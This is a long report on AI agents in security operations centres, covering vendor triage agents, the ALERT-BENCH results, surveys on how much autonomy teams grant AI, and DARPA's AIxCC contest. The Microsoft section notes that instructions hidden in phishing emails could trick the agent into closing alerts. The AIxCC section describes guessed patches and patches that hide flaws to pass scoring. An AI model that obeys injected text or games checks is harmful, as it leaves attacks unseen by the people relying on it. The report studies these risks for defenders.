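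The trial was also small. In April, Google Cloud's *Google Agentic SOC trial details* gave an end date of 30 June and allowed the higher subscription tiers 20 investigations an hour. By August, Google Cloud's *Participate in the Agentic SOC trial* had moved the end date to 31 August and cut the limit to ten an hour for everyone, of which five could start automatically. Five automatic investigations an hour is 120 a day, or 4% of the 3,000 daily alerts that Fuchs gives for an enterprise. The agent does not queue alerts beyond the limit, so people have to investigate them or leave them. Under the August terms, customers on the lowest tier have to pay to keep using the agent after the trial, while the higher tiers get a limited allowance with their subscription.

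### CrowdStrike's "bounded autonomy"

In February 2025, CrowdStrike added an agent called Detection Triage to its AI system, Charlotte AI. The agent judges alerts from laptops and servers. CrowdStrike (2025) described its approach as "customer-defined bounded autonomy", meaning that the customer decides when and how automated actions happen.

According to CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI*, the agent evaluates alerts from the company's own products and returns a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation. The customer's criteria and playbooks then determine whether the alert is closed, escalated or sent to somebody. By default, Charlotte AI takes no response actions, and its prebuilt agents only produce information, summaries and recommendations. An authorised member of the security team must configure any action that affects the organisation's systems, and can choose whether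 each one runs automatically or waits for approval.

"Bounded autonomy" can therefore mean L1, L2 or L3, depending on the customer's settings. VentureBeat uses the phrase more narrowly, to mean that agents handle triage but people approve containment when severity is high. Defender's automatic containment is almost the reverse, since it acts without approval because the attack is severe. VentureBeat advises teams to specify which kinds of alert an agent may act on, which always need a person however confident the agent is, and what happens when confidence is low.

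CrowdStrike reports that Charlotte AI's verdicts match those of the company's expert analysts more than 98% of the time. But when attacks are rare, an agent can miss many of them and still have a high agreement rate. If 20 of 1,000 alerts were real attacks, an agent that called every alert harmless would agree with a perfect analyst 98% of the time. To judge the risk of letting the agent close alerts automatically, a customer would need to know how often it called an alert harmless when the analysts did not.

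The company also claims that the agent saves customers more than 40 hours a week on average. It calculated this by allowing five minutes per alert, so 40 hours corresponds to 480 alerts. At a 2% disagreement rate, the agent and the experts would differ on about ten of those each week. If a customer closes alerts based only on the agent's verdict, nobody would see the ones it wrongly judged harmless.

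### Microsoft's phishing agent

Microsoft introduced its Phishing Triage Agent as one of 11 agents for Security Copilot, its AI service for security teams. The agent, since renamed the Security Alert Triage Agent, is now generally available for handling emails that employees have reported as suspicious. By May 2026 it could also handle certain cloud and identity alerts in preview. The identity alerts include password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts.

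When an employee reports an email, the agent automatically examines it and reaches a verdict. If it finds a false alarm, it marks the alert as a false positive and resolves it. If it finds a real threat, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. Closure is therefore at L3 once an administrator has set up the agent. If the agent closes an alert wrongly, it also overrules the employee who reported the email.

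The agent cannot start a response, so people or other parts of Defender have to remove an email or disable an account. For email alerts, the agent needs permission to read messages and basic security data, and it can change only the alerts themselves. A Security Administrator, one of the more powerful roles in a Microsoft environment, sets the agent up, chooses which types of alert it handles and can pause or remove it.

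Defender could close these reports automatically before the agent existed. A built-in rule resolves them, and customers have to switch it off to use the agent, which skips alerts that are already resolved. The agent adds an investigation for organisations that relied on the rule, but removes a human check for those whose analysts read every report.

Analysts can correct the agent's verdicts and, for email alerts, teach it. For example, an analyst might write that genuine emails about employee benefits always come from a certain domain. The agent turns this into a lesson, shows the analyst its interpretation, checks the lesson against earlier ones and applies it to similar emails later. Anyone with the same permissions as the agent can add a lesson, but only a Security Administrator can reject one. This makes it easier to expand the range of alerts the agent closes than to reduce it again,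 and a careless lesson could lead the agent to close many alerts before an administrator noticed.

The agent also routinely reads text written by attackers. Zeltser's default for such an agent is L2 or lower wherever a mistake would be damaging, but Microsoft's agent closes alerts at L3. Its narrow permissions prevent instructions hidden in an email from making it delete a mailbox, but those instructions might still lead it to classify a phishing email as harmless and close the alert.

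| | Google | CrowdStrike | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Logs, case details and threat intelligence | Alerts from CrowdStrike products and related data | Reported emails, alerts and basic security data |
| Closes alerts by default | No (L1) | No (L1) | Yes, if judged harmless (L3) |
| Closes alerts after further configuration | Yes, through a playbook (L3) | Yes, through a playbook (L3) | Already does |
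| Starts a response | Only through a playbook | Only if configured, with or without approval | No |
| Who sets the limit | Whoever edits the playbook | Authorised members of the security team | A Security Administrator |

### How often research agents close the wrong alert

No benchmark yet compares commercial products, according to Vectra AI. Researchers have instead tested agents they built themselves on general-purpose models.

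The most useful test of alert closure is ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026. They replayed four days of recorded activity from an organisation's network through a working SIEM and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 belonged to an attack and 1,022 were harmless. An agent received one alert at a time, chose which log searches to run, and dismissed the alert or escalated it to an analyst.

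The test covered five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The simplest design, which made up to three searches and then answered, did best, but it still dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). The worst design dismissed 70.2%. The simplest design classified roughly 93% of all alerts correctly because most were harmless and it almost never escalated those. An agent can therefore score well overall while missing many attacks, and CrowdStrike's agreement rate has the same weakness.

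The investigation records suggest that the agents missed so much partly because they often treated an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless, although it may only mean that they searched for the wrong thing. One design, which chose each search based on the results of the last, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned anything, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned a record. The agents also put no more effort into investigating alerts they dismissed than alerts they escalated, although only dismissals go unchecked.

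Asking an agent to review its own verdicts made them less accurate overall. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but overturned 79 correct ones, and in another it corrected 25 and overturned 132. Most of the first design's changes came without any new evidence, so the agent was reinterpreting the same facts.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, the team of agents that investigated rebecca.blake's login. One agent must commit to a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. The third may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the search has been thorough enough. On the same alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents per alert, so 3,000 alerts a day would cost about $330.

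That improvement could determine whether automatic closure is worthwhile. Suppose one alert in 1,000 is a real attack, a far smaller share than in the benchmark. If the miss rates stayed the same, about one closure in 2,500 would be wrong with the simplest design and one in 32,000 with AIDA. Under the costs assumed earlier, at most one closure in 10,000 could be wrong, so only AIDA could close alerts without a check.

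The miss rates may well change, however. In the benchmark, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules about web-server errors, and no harmless alerts came from either rule. A playbook that escalated those two kinds of alert and closed everything else would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. The agents could not have known this in advance, so the test still shows how they handle evidence. But it is a poor guide to their accuracy in an organisation where harmless web errors are common.

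AIDA's few misses also included one of the two alerts about privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains an administrator's powers. Two alerts are too few to calculate a rate from, but missing an alert at this stage can lead to serious harm. A second recorded attack produced 337 alerts, 20 of them attack alerts, and AIDA missed one of the 20. It had searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, found only the original alert, and closed it.

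### Which models the benchmarks cover

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, which makes it old for a test published in October 2026. Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA with five models whose weights anyone can download, on a smaller set of 300 alerts. They scored each with F1, which combines precision P with recall R, the share of attack alerts that the agent escalates:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Model | F1 with AIDA |
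|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.952 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0.777 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.717 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.656 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.098 |

The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. The small Qwen model matched GPT-4.1's score on these alerts and outscored models many times its size, so a customer can't judge an agent by the size of its model. ALERT-BENCH has not tested the newest closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which might miss fewer attacks even in the simple designs.

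*SIR-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 794 cases based on 129 patterns of real incidents and gives credit only for concrete new findings, not for restating the alert. Vectra AI reports that the one agent tested, which the benchmark's creators built, recognised 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. The paper's estimate for experienced analysts under time pressure is 85–90% and 70–80%, respectively. By these figures, the agent misses fewer attacks than the analysts and rejects a similar share of false alarms, though the test covers activity logs from a single cloud service.

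*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models on incident analysis, including alert triage, and concluded that their reasoning and reliability still needed to improve. Vectra AI reports much worse results on two harder benchmarks. In SecRespond (July 2026), 23 leading models had to investigate and repair attacks on ten simulated networks, and none fully succeeded on any. In the Cyber Defense Benchmark (April 2026), the best of five leading models correctly flagged an average of only 3.8% of what it should have found. A security vendor wrote the Cyber Defense Benchmark but did not test its own product.

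These results conflict less than they seem to. SecRespond's agents reliably found the problems that an alert pointed to, but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert and to plan a complete repair. Judging an alert is easier because the alert gives the agent a starting point. An agent that judges alerts well may still be unable to establish how far an intruder got.

### A team that gave up unconstrained agents

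At Black Hat USA 2026, a security conference held in August, one engineering team said it had "abandoned unconstrained agent autonomy in favor of LangGraph's bounded creativity model", according to Vectra AI. Vectra AI does not name the team, but its description fits the games platform Roblox. *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026* (Rousseau, 2026) lists the Roblox engineers Shoufu Luo and Zhenda Hu as speakers on this subject.

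LangGraph is a programming framework in which developers divide an agent's work into stages and set the order in which stages may follow one another. The model can still choose what to do within a stage. Roblox (2026) describes two systems. One plans a search for hidden intruders, runs it on live SIEM data, changes direction when necessary and judges the result. The other writes new detection rules in five stages, including a review by an opposing agent and a test on a running system.

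CrowdStrike's customers limit which actions an agent may take, while the Black Hat team fixed the order in which its agents work. An agent could be tightly restricted in one of these ways and free in the other. AIDA always works in a fixed order, from verdict to challenge to decision, and makes at most five searches in a round. The Black Hat team's account is a single case without published figures, but ALERT-BENCH gives a good reason to believe it. An agent that decides for itself when to stop may close an alert after one empty search, whereas a fixed stage can force it to look again.

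The security operations centre (SOC) at the Black Hat conference also left final decisions to people. Cisco, which helped to run it, used agents to summarise, sort alerts and gather evidence. Automatic verdicts are difficult at Black Hat because its training rooms are full of activity that would look like an attack on any office network. Judging such an alert requires knowing which room the traffic came from and what the class was doing.

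### Gartner's view of the market

The research firm Gartner tracks new technologies on its "Hype Cycle", a curve that rises from an early trigger to a peak of inflated expectations, falls, and then levels off as the technology proves useful. In June 2026 it placed AI SOC agents at the peak, one stage further than in 2025. The security vendors Vectra AI and Critical Start both report the placement at the peak. According to Vectra AI, Gartner also rated the agents' maturity as embryonic and estimated that they had reached 1–5% of the market.

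Gartner distinguishes these agents, which act autonomously, from assistants, which only support a person. It warns buyers about "agent washing", or selling assistants as agents. Google's agent fits both categories because it investigates on its own but then only advises.

Critical Start also reports that Pete Shoard of Gartner predicts analysts will increasingly validate investigations instead of carrying them out. How much this protects an organisation depends on which investigations they validate. An agent sends analysts the alerts it finds suspicious, so they will see its false alarms. They would also have to review a sample of the alerts it closed to find threats it wrongly dismissed.

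## What security teams let AI do, in four surveys from 2026

The manuals for these products show what an AI system may do by default, but customers can change many of the settings. Four surveys published in 2026 asked security staff how they use AI in practice. Two, by the vendors Prophet Security and Darktrace, asked how much AI may do without approval, and both suggest that roughly one organisation in six or seven lets it take some actions alone. The other two, by SANS, cover how widely teams use AI and how often it fails.

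### Prophet Security's 250 respondents

*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 40% of the 250 security leaders and practitioners surveyed use AI in their security operations center (SOC). Another 56% are evaluating or piloting it, and 4% have ruled it out. Prophet Security, which sells an AI platform for security operations, commissioned the survey from ViB. IT-Online (2026) describes the 40% as using AI in their "day-to-day SOC workflows", so teams that only occasionally consult a chatbot may not be included.

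The autonomy figures appear to cover only the roughly 100 respondents whose teams already run AI. Of these, 13% restrict the AI to reading and sorting alerts, and 44% let it recommend actions that a person then carries out. Another 30% let it execute low-risk actions automatically, and 13% extend that to medium-risk ones. None allow it full autonomy without supervision, although zero in a sample of about 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

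Kohgadai does not define low or medium risk. Teams might disagree about whether isolating a laptop is low-risk, and a team whose AI only labels alerts could also say that the AI executes low-risk actions.

Respondents could choose several answers to a separate question about how their teams check the AI's verdicts. A person reviews every verdict before closure at 57% of the teams, and senior analysts check a sample at 40%. Nineteen percent rely on accuracy figures from the vendor, and 5% have no formal process.

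The combined share of teams whose AI only reads or recommends is also 57%, by coincidence, but these may not be the same teams. For example, a team could let its AI disable a stolen account immediately and still have an analyst read every verdict before the alert closes.

Respondents' estimates of the AI's accuracy help explain their caution. Only 30% say it agrees with an experienced analyst at least 90% of the time, whereas CrowdStrike reports 98% for its agent. Another 44% put agreement at 70–89%, and 22% at 50–69%. The median organisation surveyed receives roughly 100 alerts a day, so agreement of 70–89% would mean about 11 to 30 disputed verdicts daily.

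That median is also far below the 3,000 daily alerts that Fuchs gives for enterprises. In *Security Teams are Drowning in Alerts, Turning to AI*, Smith (2025) says a similar figure from Prophet's previous survey applies to companies with at least 20,000 employees. Many smaller teams could read every verdict.

### Darktrace's 1,500 respondents

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* surveyed more than 1,500 security professionals in 14 countries. They rated the current level of AI autonomy in their security operations center. Most (70%) rated it medium, meaning that AI can act with human approval. Another 14% rated it high, meaning that AI can act independently and take some remediation actions, and 13% rated it low, meaning that AI only makes recommendations. A further 2% said AI plays no role in decisions, and 1% were not sure.

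The two sets of answers fit the L0 to L4 scale as follows.

| What the AI may do | Level | Prophet, teams running AI | Darktrace, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | L0 | Not applicable | 2% |
| Read and sort alerts only | L1 at most | 13% | No such answer |
| Recommend actions | L1 | 44% | 13% |
| Act after approval | L2 | No such answer | 70% |
| Act alone on some things | L3 | 43% | 14%, including any L4 |
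| Act without supervision | L4 | 0% | Counted in the row above |

The figures for recommendations, 44% in Prophet's survey and 13% in Darktrace's, may differ because the surveys offered different answers. None of the Prophet answers that Kohgadai reports describes an AI that acts once a person clicks "approve", so teams with that arrangement would probably have chosen "recommend" as the nearest answer. Prophet's 44% may therefore include many teams that Darktrace would count in its 70%.

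Darktrace also found that 74% of respondents are limiting AI's autonomy in their SOC until it can explain its outputs better. Yet 89% say they already have good visibility into the reasoning behind those outputs. The two shares add up to 163%, so at least 63% of respondents must have said both.

These answers are compatible if respondents can see the AI's reasoning but do not find it good enough to act on. Some respondents may have agreed with both statements because both sound responsible. Either way, better explanations might not lead all of the 74% to remove the approval step. A clear explanation can still be wrong, and it does not reduce the harm from a mistaken containment.

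### Reconciling 43% with 14%

Prophet's 43% is a share of the teams running AI, whereas Darktrace's 14% is a share of everyone it asked. Converting Prophet's figure to the same base gives

0.43 × 0.40 = 0.17

or about 17% of all its respondents. If both samples were random, the margin of error would be about five percentage points for Prophet's figure and two for Darktrace's, so the two results would be statistically indistinguishable.

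The calculation assumes that no team still evaluating or piloting AI lets it act alone. Those teams make up 56% of Prophet's sample. If one in ten of them allowed some automatic action during a pilot, the total would rise from 17% to about 23%.

Comparing only organisations that use AI reveals a larger problem. Only 2% of Darktrace's respondents said that AI plays no role in decisions, whereas 60% of Prophet's were not yet running it. Among organisations that use AI, the share letting it act alone is therefore still about 14% in Darktrace's survey, but 43% in Prophet's.

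The most likely explanation is that the two companies counted different things as AI. Darktrace's respondents included older techniques, such as the supervised machine learning that 67% of them have in their security products. Prophet's 40% are probably early users of newer investigation tools and may be more willing to delegate. The agreement between 17% and 14% is therefore partly luck. It supports a rough estimate of the share of all organisations that let AI act alone, but neither survey reliably measures how common this is among organisations that have adopted an AI agent.

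### What the two SANS surveys measured

SANS surveyed 536 security and IT practitioners whose organisations were already implementing AI or planning to, and asked 57 senior leaders a separate set of questions. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that the share of organisations actively using AI in their cybersecurity strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. If the 2025 sample also included organisations with no plans to implement AI, some of the rise comes from the change in who answered.

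Reports of significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% to 63% over the same year. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor quoted in the report, thinks teams now use AI on a large enough scale to see its faults, and doubts that it has become worse. About two-thirds of practitioners said an AI security tool had misled them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times.

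Automated incident response was one of the most common uses, at 39%. This is much higher than Darktrace's 14% because it covers any use of AI for incident response, regardless of who approves the result. A team could choose "automated incident response" if its AI gathers evidence and drafts a plan (L1), isolates a computer after an analyst agrees (L2), or isolates the computer on its own (L3).

A question about deployment maturity came closer to measuring autonomy. Among practitioners whose organisations use AI, 7% (about 5% of the whole sample) called their deployment "fully autonomous", which the survey defined as operating "with very little oversight". Respondents could choose only one description, and the others included "experimental" and "mission-critical". A team whose AI isolates workstations on its own but does nothing else would probably have chosen one of those, so the 7% would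 leave out many L3 arrangements.

SANS also asked which decisions practitioners would trust AI to make without human interaction. The most common answer was classifying threats (49%), while 37% chose responding to incidents and 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. So at least 7% trust AI to respond to an incident but not to confirm that there is one. This is odd, because the case for automatic containment depends mainly on how often the detection is right.

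According to Bromiley, only 37% of teams track their AI tools' precision, 25% track recall and 17% formally track the false-positive rate. Without these numbers, a team has little basis for deciding whether to stop requiring human approval, even if it knows how many hours the AI has saved.

The annual SANS survey of SOCs drew answers from 444 practitioners and, separately, 69 leaders. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 36% answered yes to the question "Is AI/ML a defined part of your SOC operations?" Another 43% said they use AI/ML tools outside any defined workflow, bringing the total who use AI to 79%. The rest either prohibit it or did not know.

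The 43% probably have little to do with automatic action. An analyst who pastes a suspicious command into a chatbot is using AI outside the workflow, but the chatbot cannot disconnect anything. The risk at L1 is that the analyst acts on a wrong answer. A defined workflow could have any autonomy level, so the 36% does not measure autonomy either.

### Executives and analysts give different answers

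Darktrace broke its autonomy question down by job. A CISO, or chief information security officer, is the executive responsible for an organisation's security.

| Role | Acts alone | Acts after approval | Only recommends | No role | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISOs | 18% | 75% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| IT managers | 15% | 71% | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| Security architects | 9% | 61% | 25% | 3% | 3% |
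| Threat analysts | 9% | 58% | 27% | 2% | 4% |

CISOs were twice as likely as analysts to say that AI acts alone. Darktrace suggests that leaders believe their organisations have deployed the most advanced technology, while practitioners have a more realistic view.

The gap is wider for AI that only recommends actions, which 27% of analysts but only 5% of CISOs reported. Both groups could be describing the same arrangement. If the AI proposes disabling an account and an analyst then does it by hand, the AI has only made a recommendation, but a CISO who sees only the finished incident may think the AI acted with approval.

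Darktrace did not publish a comparison of CISOs and analysts at the same companies, so some of the difference may come from differences between their employers. Analysts may also be mistaken, since someone who handles email alerts may not know that another product isolates laptops automatically.

Other surveys found similar results on trust. In a survey by the security vendor Exabeam, 29% of teams trusted AI to act on its own, but only 10% of analysts did, according to DigiWorld's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners*. Darktrace's *Survey findings* (2025) reported that about half of security operations staff doubted that AI would block and automatically respond to AI-powered threats, compared with less than a quarter of executives. However, these questions measure confidence, and a team may trust a tool it is not allowed to use, or the reverse.

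SANS found the opposite for deployment, with practitioners reporting more advanced use of AI than leaders did. Among respondents using AI, 11% of practitioners called it mission-critical and 7% called it fully autonomous. Only one leader chose mission-critical, and the leaders' other answers imply that none chose fully autonomous. The number of leaders is small, but the result weakens the claim that executives always exaggerate how much AI does.

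Leaders may know less about daily practice. In Crowley's survey, 24% of leaders named a lack of visibility across the organisation as the biggest barrier to using their SOC fully, the most common answer. According to Bromiley, 50% of leaders said their organisation has a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners.

### Why the surveys show no trend in autonomy

The published results don't include answers to the same question about approval from 2024, 2025 and 2026, which would be the best evidence of a trend. Prophet surveyed SOC teams in 2025, and Darktrace surveyed security professionals in 2024 and 2025, but neither company's published findings from those years include the autonomy question.

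*SANS 2024 AI Survey* (Edmonson and Bromiley, 2024) found that 43% of organisations used AI in their cybersecurity strategy. That share rose to 50% in 2025 and 78% in 2026. Among organisations using AI, the share reporting significant shortcomings rose from 39% in 2024 to 45% in 2025 and 63% in 2026. Neither increase shows whether people stopped approving actions before AI tools took them.

Automated incident response looks more promising, but the trend depends on how one calculates it. In 2024, 49% of organisations using AI used it for this purpose. SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 AI Survey* (2025) reports that 26% used AI to respond to incidents, and the 2026 figure is 39%. Taken at face value, the share fell by almost half and then partly recovered.

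But the 49% in 2024 covers only the 43% of respondents who used AI, which makes it 21% of all respondents. If the 2025 figure covers all respondents and the 2026 figure covers only AI users, the share of all respondents rises steadily from 21% to 26% to 30%. The summary of the 2025 survey does not give the base for its figure, and "respond to incidents" may not mean the same as "automated incident response". These figures therefore can't establish a trend in use, let alone in autonomy.

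The SOC survey allows one comparison between years, because its question about defined workflows was the same in 2025 and 2026. Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, found that 40% used AI outside a defined workflow, close to the 43% in 2026. No other answer drew more than 29.5% in 2025, so the share that had made AI a defined part of operations rose by at least six points, to 36% in 2026. Teams are building AI into their procedures, but the question does not cover whether those procedures include a human approval step.

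### Who paid for the numbers

Companies that sell security products sponsored all four surveys. Prophet Security's *State of AI in Security Operations 2026* (2026) calls its research "vendor-neutral" because ViB conducted it independently, but Prophet commissioned it. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) points out that the respondents reported all the figures themselves.

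Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a blog post about the survey, restates the 14% as 86% who do not allow "even small remediation actions without human oversight". The survey's answers did not mention small actions, and the 86% includes people who were not sure. The post then argues that taking people out of the loop saves time because waiting for their confirmation delays responses. Darktrace, which sponsored the survey, sells an autonomous mode that acts without human confirmation.

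SANS has more sponsors, so it depends less on any one of them. SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 companies behind its AI survey, including Google and Microsoft. The sponsorship brochure for an earlier edition, SANS Institute's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Survey* (2024), promised sponsors 500 sales leads and a chance to "drive credibility for your company". Matt Bromiley, who wrote the 2026 report, also works at Prophet Security, so the Prophet and SANS surveys are less independent of each other than they appear.

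These interests could push the autonomy figures in either direction. A vendor can use a high figure to suggest that cautious customers are falling behind, or a low one to suggest a problem for it to solve, as Darktrace does. The published counts are probably more trustworthy than the conclusions drawn from them, although the choice of respondents and questions can bias the counts too.

### What people say and what the software does

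None of these surveys checked the answers against a product's actual settings. This is a serious gap because a respondent can honestly report that AI needs approval even though software in their organisation acts without it.

Microsoft Defender is the clearest example, because its approval setting does not apply to automatic containment. A manager who chose that setting could reasonably have picked "AI can take action with human approval" in Darktrace's survey. Other managers may think of Defender as antivirus software and not count it as AI. Either mistake would make the 14% too low as a measure of what software does alone.

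Vendors' default settings probably matter to many security teams. In Crowley's 2026 survey, the most common approach to AI tools, at 38%, was to use a vendor's product without customisation. The vendor then largely determines how much the tool can do without approval, regardless of the customer's policy. Many organisations have no policy on this use of AI. Bromiley found that 41% use generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, while 39% use it informally with none.

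Executives may also overstate a tool's autonomy if they know the company's policy but not how the tool is configured. A policy may permit automatic containment while administrators leave the product in recommend-only mode or exclude so many machines that it rarely acts. This could explain part of the difference between CISOs' and analysts' answers in Darktrace's survey.

Product logs would settle much of this. A researcher could use Defender's Action center to count how many containments took effect last month without human approval. Microsoft and Darktrace could publish such counts across their customers, along with the share of customers that have turned off automatic action.

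## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, where no human could intervene

None of the teams in Prophet Security's survey let AI work without supervision, but the United States government has run a contest that required it. In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. When scoring began, the organisers locked the teams out of their own systems.

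DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set prizes totalling $29.5 million and required finalists to release their systems as open-source software. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in the summer of 2025. An earlier DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, also tested fully autonomous systems, but on simplified programs in an artificial environment. AIxCC used real open-source projects, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and let the systems call commercial language models.

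Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference that August. They studied the finalists' code, the scoring database and the systems' logs. Some of them belonged to Team Atlanta, which won, and others to Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest, so they are not neutral. But at least two experts reviewed each system's code, and all seven teams could comment on the description of their techniques.

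### What the systems had to do

The organisers planted flaws in real C and Java projects, writing most of them by hand so that no language model could have memorised them. A "full scan" gave a system 12 hours to search a whole project, as a developer might before a new release. A "delta scan" gave it six hours to find flaws introduced by one particular change. The scored round lasted about 143 hours and contained 48 scored challenges with 63 planted flaws. A system could receive up to eight challenges at once, according to *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025).

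DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) explains how the organisers enforced the ban on human help. They revoked each team's access to its cloud account when the round opened and restored it within seven days of the close. During the round, a system could reach only the contest's server, approved commercial models and whatever it needed to build and run the software. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, and submissions made after a team exceeded either budget did not count.

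The competition was L4 on the scale of autonomy. The systems had limits, as they would at L3, but no person handled the exceptions, and the organisers reviewed the submissions only afterwards. DARPA could allow this because a bad patch lost points but never reached a computer that anyone relied on.

People had still done some of the work beforehand. Every scored challenge came with harnesses, which are small programs that feed input to one part of the software. A system could score only for flaws that a harness could reach. The organisers did not score five other challenges that had no harness.

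### How the points worked

In an ordinary open-source project, a maintainer decides whether a fix is any good. In the contest, a scoring formula did.

| Submission | Most points | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | Crash the program reliably |
| Patch | 6 | Remove the flaw and pass the project's tests |
| Assessment of a report | 1 | Judge correctly whether a reported flaw was real |
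| Bundle | 7 | Link a proof, patch or report about the same flaw |

A wrong bundle lost as many points as a right one would have gained. The value of the other three fell steadily to half by the deadline:

time multiplier = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

A patch that arrived three hours into a six-hour challenge was therefore worth 4.5 points instead of 6. A second multiplier applied to the system's whole score on the challenge, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate:

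accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A system lost almost no points at 90% accuracy, 6% of its points at 50%, and 13% at 40%. This penalty was lenient, since few maintainers would put up with a contributor whose submissions were wrong half the time.

The organisers tested each patch against every proof of the same flaw, including those from rival teams. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that this rewarded patches that removed the cause of a flaw over those that only filtered out one input. The guide also banned "Superman defenses", unrealistic patches that hide a problem. For example, a system could not remove every instruction that frees memory to fix a bug in which a program frees the same memory twice.

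DARPA also dropped an important safeguard for the final. In the 2024 semifinal, a system could score for a patch only if it had its own proof of the flaw. This rule disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws, so DARPA accepted patches without a proof in the final. Each team then had to decide whether its system should submit such patches.

The formula barely penalized an occasional wrong guess. Suppose a system has earned 16 points on a challenge, from two proofs and two patches at full value. One wrong patch would lower r to 0.8 and subtract less than 0.03 points, while a correct one would add at least 3, so a guess would be worthwhile even with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success. But ten wrong patches would lower r to 0.29 and subtract about four points, so a system that guessed freely needed some limit on its guesses.

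### One flaw from discovery to submission

One of the planted flaws was a path traversal flaw in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archive files. This kind of flaw lets a malicious archive write files outside the destination folder. Attackers usually do this by putting "../", meaning "go up one folder", in a file's name. They can disguise it as "%2e%2e%2f", which a program decodes to "../", so the correct fix was to decode the name before cleaning up the path.

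A cyber reasoning system starts by building the software and running its harnesses. It then fuzzes the program, feeding it huge numbers of altered inputs and keeping those that reach new parts of the code. A sanitizer, a tool that watches the running program, reports when an input does something dangerous. But random changes rarely produce a correctly encoded path. Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional fuzzer on this flaw three times, for up to six hours on 16 processor cores, and it found nothing.

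A language model can find a working input by reading the code. Because this was a delta scan, the model could look at the recent change, notice the encoding and work out what kind of name would get through. In most of the finalists' systems, it would then write a short Python script to generate the input instead of writing the input directly. If the resulting archive triggers the sanitizer, the system has proof of the vulnerability and submits it immediately.

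To produce a patch, the system then gives a model the sanitizer's report and lets it search the code for the cause. The model writes a change, and the system rebuilds the library, runs the proof again and usually runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the system returns the result to the model, which tries again. If everything passes, the system checks that it has not already submitted a patch for the same flaw, submits the new one and bundles it with the proof.

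The checks can still pass a bad patch. If the model had blocked only names containing "%2e", the system's own proof would have stopped working and the project's tests would probably have passed. But "%2E" means the same thing, so a rival's proof with a capital E would still have worked, and the patch would have scored nothing.

### The seven finalists

The systems differed in how much they relied on language models and in whether they submitted patches without a proof. The figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

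| Team | Score | Accurate patches | Patches without a proof | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 31 of 37 | Never | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 19 of 24 | Never | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 20 of 63 | After 45 minutes, if earlier patches had succeeded | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 14 of 60 | After half the time had passed | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 of 11 | Never | $57,800 |
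| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 3 of 4 | Never | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 3 | In the last 30 minutes | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, combined as many methods as it could. Its system, Atlantis, ran several kinds of fuzzer alongside agents that looked for flaws by reading code. Eight agents tried to write each patch, and the system stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its checks. Two of the eight were ordinary open-source coding agents. The team also trained a small model to pick out the code a patching agent needed to see.

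Trail of Bits, a New York security company, took almost the opposite approach with Buttercup. It divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where older tools fell short. It avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones could handle small, well-defined problems. Four agents worked on each patch. One found the cause, one chose a strategy, one wrote the code and one analysed failures. Trail of Bits (2025) called its cost of $181 per point remarkably efficient, though Theori's was about $151, based on the spending figures in the table.

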